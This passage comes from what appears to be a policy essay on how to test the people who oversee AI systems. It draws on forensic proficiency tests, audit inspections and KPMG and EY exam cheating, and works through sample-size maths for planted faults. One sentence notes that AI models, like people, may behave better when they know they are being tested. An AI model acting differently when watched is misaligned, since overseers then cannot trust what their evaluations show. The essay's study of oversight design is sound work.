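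Losing good candidates is more serious in AI than in accounting because AI has fewer of them. A law that required experience with frontier models would also favour industry insiders, who would bring the same conflicts of interest that boards face when they recruit AI experts. ISACA's entry requirement instead favours auditors and accountants. A researcher who has spent years finding flaws in models can't get the certificate without first qualifying as one or the other.

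Companies can also comply with a credential rule without changing anything. Under Section 407, most large companies could name a director they already had. A modest minimum credential still seems better than relying on the employer's word that someone is competent, provided that people with unusual backgrounds can qualify another way, such as by passing a test.

### Proficiency tests in forensic laboratories

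Forensic laboratories have taken performance tests for decades. A supplier sends each laboratory samples with known answers, such as fingerprints from a known person, and marks the results. Accreditation bodies generally require laboratories to take these tests.

These tests have revealed problems that no résumé would show. In 1995 the main American supplier, Collaborative Testing Services, sent a fingerprint test to laboratories. Of the 156 working examiners who took it, only 44% got every answer right, and 22% matched at least one print to the wrong person.

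But laboratories pay for the tests and have no reason to want hard ones. In 2016 President Obama's council of science advisers quoted the head of the same supplier as saying that "easy tests are favored by the community". Companies that paid for a test of AI auditors would have the same preference, so a regulator would need to control how hard the test is.

The participants also know they are being tested, and people, like AI models, may behave better when they know this. Houston's forensic laboratory therefore started slipping fake cases into its examiners' normal work in 2015. By the end of 2018, the examiners had completed 901 fake cases and recognised only 51, or about 6%. In one set of 144 fake fingerprint cases, they made no false identifications, though they made more errors of other kinds.

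Testing overseers with fake faults would be easy to copy for people who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time. It is riskier for a board, since a fake fault in a real safety report could distort a decision, so someone would have to tell the directors about it before they voted.

### Inspections of audit firms

Another way to judge performance is to check completed work. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected the firms that audit US listed companies by reviewing the files of selected audits. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. In 2024 the figure was 39% overall and 20% at the four largest firms.

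Licensed accountants led these audits, so a licence doesn't guarantee good work. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the 39% figure doesn't apply to audits in general. An audit with too little evidence can also reach the right answer by luck.

Inspections seem to have driven out some weak auditors. The accounting researchers Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Act, and that these firms were worse on average than those that stayed. Inspections were only part of the Act, so the exits can't all be attributed to them. To use this method for AI, an inspector would need access to the auditors' files. Illinois hasn't clearly given any state body access even to the full reports.

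### How many faults a test needs

Suppose a company wants to know which of two candidates is better at finding faults in safety reports. One would find 60% of all such faults and the other 80%, but the company doesn't know this. It gives each of them n planted faults and compares the scores. Two properties of the test determine how large n must be. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when there isn't one, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, and researchers often aim for 80%. The number of faults per candidate is then about

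n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the variation due to luck. With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.8, this gives

7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04 ≈ 78,

or about 80 faults for each candidate. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. Telling 70% from 80% takes about 290.

The formula assumes the candidate's chance of finding one fault is independent of finding another, which it won't be if several are in the same report. A candidate who is tired that day, or who doesn't understand the report's subject, will miss more than one. If each report has m faults and the correlation between finding one and finding another is ρ, the company must multiply the number of faults, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With eight faults per report and a correlation of 0.1, it needs 136 faults instead of 80, spread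 over 17 reports.

Testing candidates on independent faults in short excerpts would be more efficient. Suppose the test has 80 excerpts with one fault each and 80 with none, to catch people who flag everything. At half an hour per excerpt, it takes 80 hours, or two working weeks. Paying candidates $250 an hour would cost $20,000 each. Writing the 80 faults would cost $200,000 if each takes a specialist ten hours at the same rate. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that a frontier developer could easily afford the test and that a small firm with one hiring system could not.

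Some decisions need less evidence. With 20 faults each, the difference between the two candidates would be statistically significant only 29% of the time, but the better one would get the higher score in about nine cases out of ten. That is good enough for a committee that has to appoint one of them. A regulator that wants to refuse someone a licence needs stronger evidence, but it only has to compare one person with a fixed standard. Telling 60% from 80% then takes roughly 40 faults.

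How easily people can be tested also depends on their job. Someone who approves an agent's actions could be shown two fake bad actions a week among the real ones, and would reach 80 in 40 weeks without sitting an exam. If the regulator only wants to know how good an audit firm is as a whole, the firm could divide the faults among ten reviewers, who would each need one day. Company directors are the hardest to test, because few people would take a two-week exam for a seat on a board.

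### Leaks and outdated tests

The obvious way to save money is to use the same faults again, but then candidates can learn them. If someone who would normally find 60% of the faults has seen half of them in advance, their expected score is

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%.

A leak of half the test would therefore make the worse candidate look exactly as good as the better one.

Auditors have cheated on both inspections and exams. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million after the SEC found that the firm had obtained secret lists of audits that inspectors planned to review, and had altered its files before the inspectors arrived. Some KPMG auditors had also shared answers to internal training exams. Others had lowered the pass mark on the server, so some people passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers right. In 2022 EY paid $100 million because many of its auditors had cheated on exams,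 including ethics exams for accountants.

Candidates could also cheat by pasting the excerpts into an AI model. If overseers will have the same model at work, the company may want to test the person and the model together. But it should then check how well the person does when the model is wrong, and it shouldn't let a model help grade its own safety report.

A test goes out of date even if it is kept secret. Desai describes a new certification scheme for AI agents that repeats its technical tests every quarter because the risks keep changing. A test for the people who assess those agents would also need new faults, perhaps not every quarter but certainly more often than professional exams usually change. For example, Anthropic's July report on its security incidents would have made an excellent test in August, when a good candidate might have questioned its claims about what the models believed.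 It stopped being a good test in September, because anyone who has read the company's second report knows the answer.
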